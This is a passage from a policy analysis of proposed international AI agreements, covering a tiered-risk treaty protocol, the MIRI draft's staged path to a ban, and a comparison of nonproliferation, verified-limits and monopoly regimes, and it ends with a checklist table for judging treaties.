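Another way to combine severities is to let the rule depend on the system. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a broad treaty of principles from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. States would then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. The proposed safety protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world:

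- Negligible risk: there are no common restrictions, though countries may have their own.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities can issue under common standards.
- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist.

A scientific commission would estimate the risks, and a political council would decide how much risk to accept. An agency would set standards and check compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but the protocol should eventually apply to every state.

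The tiers are appealing because governments don't have to agree now on how dangerous AI will become. Cass-Beggs and colleagues consider two scenarios. If AI advances slowly and safety research succeeds, national regulators handle nearly everything, with common rules on security and on the open release of dangerous models. If AI advances quickly and nobody learns to control it, many of the most advanced systems move to the joint laboratory. Even the laboratory does not train the most powerful ones, and outsiders lose access to the necessary computing power.

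The protocol could therefore act as a ban, a licensing system or a nonproliferation rule, depending on the evidence. In principle, it also works when better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, because such a model belongs in a high tier regardless of compute. This is harder in practice because the commission has to assign a tier before the model is trained, when compute is one of the few things it knows.

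Disagreement among experts makes this harder. When the science is uncertain, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to use the most conservative reasonable estimate. They mention the nuclear industry's usual standard, a chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Suppose expert estimates of the risk from a planned model range from one in a million to one in a hundred. The conservative estimate is a hundred times the nuclear limit, so a council that copied that standard would forbid the model. Because experts disagree so widely about AI, the protocol could become a ban on all frontier development, and the outcome would depend on whose estimate counts as reasonable.

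The joint laboratory removes the race between countries, but it could lose control of a system just as any company could. Its members would also have to trust that none of their scientists took the weights home.

### The staged path in the MIRI draft

Appendix C of the MIRI draft describes how governments might get from today's talks to a full ban. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

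1. The United States and China declare some uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They start research on verification.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. Each year the two governments confidentially disclose their most consequential systems and where their data centres are, and they give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the training ceiling and research restrictions, and test ways to verify how chips are used.
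4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on making superintelligence safe.
6. It builds superintelligence with the resulting safeguards.

The United States and China have done small parts of stages one and two. They have agreed that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and they have promised a channel for AI incidents. Neither has promised to disclose its systems or announce its training runs.

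The hardest step is going from announcing a training run to cancelling it. A government that gives notice keeps its project, and may even welcome the chance to show off its lead. The appendix sets no date or trigger for moving to the next step, so the two governments could exchange information for years without limiting anything. If g is 10, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be as permissive after two years as one of 10^26 would have been at the start. The ceiling in the final text should therefore be based on tests at the time of signing, not on the 2025 draft.

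Under the draft, the process would move much faster once the agreement takes effect. Owners would have to register clusters of 10,000 or more H100s on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, 100 by day 100 and 16 by the second year. A cluster of 1,000 would need about twelve days to exceed the ceiling and one of 100 about four months, so most owners would have to register before they could break the rule.

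### A comparison that ended without a winner

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three regimes for AI with military uses. Under nonproliferation, a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and compensate everyone else. The coalition and the bioweapons rule are both forms of nonproliferation, though neither has all of these parts. Under verified limits, the powers restrict their own development, as in a ban, and let others check that they comply. Under an international monopoly, a single body controls the most advanced systems, much as the joint laboratory does in the tiered protocol.

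They found that only nonproliferation has a strong historical precedent among multilateral regimes for powerful military technology. It is easier to set up because it preserves the great powers' advantage, and easier to monitor because tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than watching what happens inside them. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

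For verified limits, they found no clear case of major powers giving up the development of a powerful military technology without a substitute. The powers that signed the Biological Weapons Convention had a substitute in nuclear weapons, which they considered superior. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits but might weaken national sovereignty. In the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, American officials concluded that inspections alone offered no security and proposed a monopoly on nuclear technology, which was never established.

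Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that it was too soon to tell which regime is most feasible. They think nonproliferation may be a necessary foundation, but it works best if the risks level off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead gained them little. If each more powerful AI system still brings a large advantage and some risk of disaster, having fewer competitors only postpones the disaster.

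The weapons precedents count against a ban, but perhaps less than they seem to, because states expected to control those weapons. A government that believed superintelligence would escape its control would have less reason to want it. Nobody can say how much less, because no major government has yet acted on that belief.

### Whether a narrow deal should come first

Supporters of starting small expect rivals to learn how to deal with each other through a modest agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how common standards among a few countries could become "stepping stones" to a broader regime. Even the MIRI draft's list of immediate steps includes working with China on standards for testing and publishing models that could help make biological weapons. A bioweapons rule could produce experienced auditors, secure places to test secret models and a record of kept promises.

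Some of that experience would help with a ban, but it wouldn't prepare inspectors to count chips or search for hidden data centres. A narrow deal would build more of the capacity needed for a ban if it also required members to declare their large data centres and announce their largest training runs.

Nuclear history supports both sides. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty showed that rivals could keep an agreement, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. But it also ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and testing continued underground for decades. In the preamble, the three countries promised to continue talks on ending all tests but set no deadline. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in 1996 and has never entered into force.

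An AI deal could use up political will in the same way. After a frightening incident, leaders might sign a bioweapons rule, announce that they had dealt with AI and return to the race. Delay also does more harm than it did with nuclear tests, because a compute ceiling becomes less useful every year that governments wait.

Whether a first deal deepens the divide between blocs depends mostly on whom it excludes. A coalition that denies China chips gives it a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would leave later negotiators with fewer chokepoints to control. A bioweapons rule that China helps found has the opposite effect. But if a few powers write any of these agreements alone, other countries may see little reason to join when the rules expand.

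Barnett's classification of what governments could lose is a better guide to the order than size is. Refusal to accept inspectors, weak deterrence and company lobbying are reversible, because leaders can change their minds. Advances in algorithms and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. Testing before release therefore belongs in the first agreement, even if little else does. Controls on research shouldn't wait until the end either, but they are among the hardest terms to get governments to accept.

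Barnett proposes that governments meanwhile take steps that don't halt anything, such as tracking chips, paying for research on monitoring and requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities. He describes the costs as relatively small, but some would fall on countries that have no say, since he also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and keeping chip factories in few places. Pakistan has already warned the Security Council against safety measures of that sort.

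A sensible compromise is to start with a narrow deal that sets a date for the next negotiation and a penalty for missing it. For example, members could lose the right to buy one another's chips if they did not agree on data centre inspections within two years.

### Questions to put to any proposed agreement

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Who could cause the harm, and does the agreement restrict them? | The likeliest culprits are the members, and the main limits apply only to outsiders. |
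| What exactly counts as a violation? | Judges would have to decide whether a system is "superintelligent". |
| What happens to the limits as algorithms improve? | The text fixes a number of FLOP, and one member can block any change. |
| What happens to models that already exist? | The plan relies on deleting them or recalling published weights. |
| Can inspectors check compliance with the methods they have now? | The agreement starts before anyone has built the devices it depends on. |
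| What does the state most likely to refuse get for joining? | It gets only a promise that the others won't punish it. |
| Who decides when to loosen the limits? | A single government can keep them forever or end them by waiting. |
| What is the next step, and when? | The members promise further talks without a date. |
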